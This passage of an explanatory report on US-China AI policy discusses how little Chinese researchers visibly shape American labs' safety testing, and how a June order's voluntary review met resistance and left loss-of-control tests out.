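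American companies have learned a lot from Chinese ones about building cheaper models, but no American developer is publicly known to have changed how it tests or delays a model because of a Chinese colleague. The company staff who contributed to the Singapore Consensus alongside Chinese researchers may have brought ideas back to their companies. A useful test question or a better way to detect deception could spread through a laboratory without anyone recording its source.

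China influences American AI policy mostly as a rival. Even the voluntary review in the June order met resistance from people who feared that it would grow into a licensing system and give China an advantage. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi had tried to counter that fear on Capitol Hill in April, but their host, Senator Sanders, already agreed with them. The officials who wrote the order five weeks later left loss of control out of its tests.
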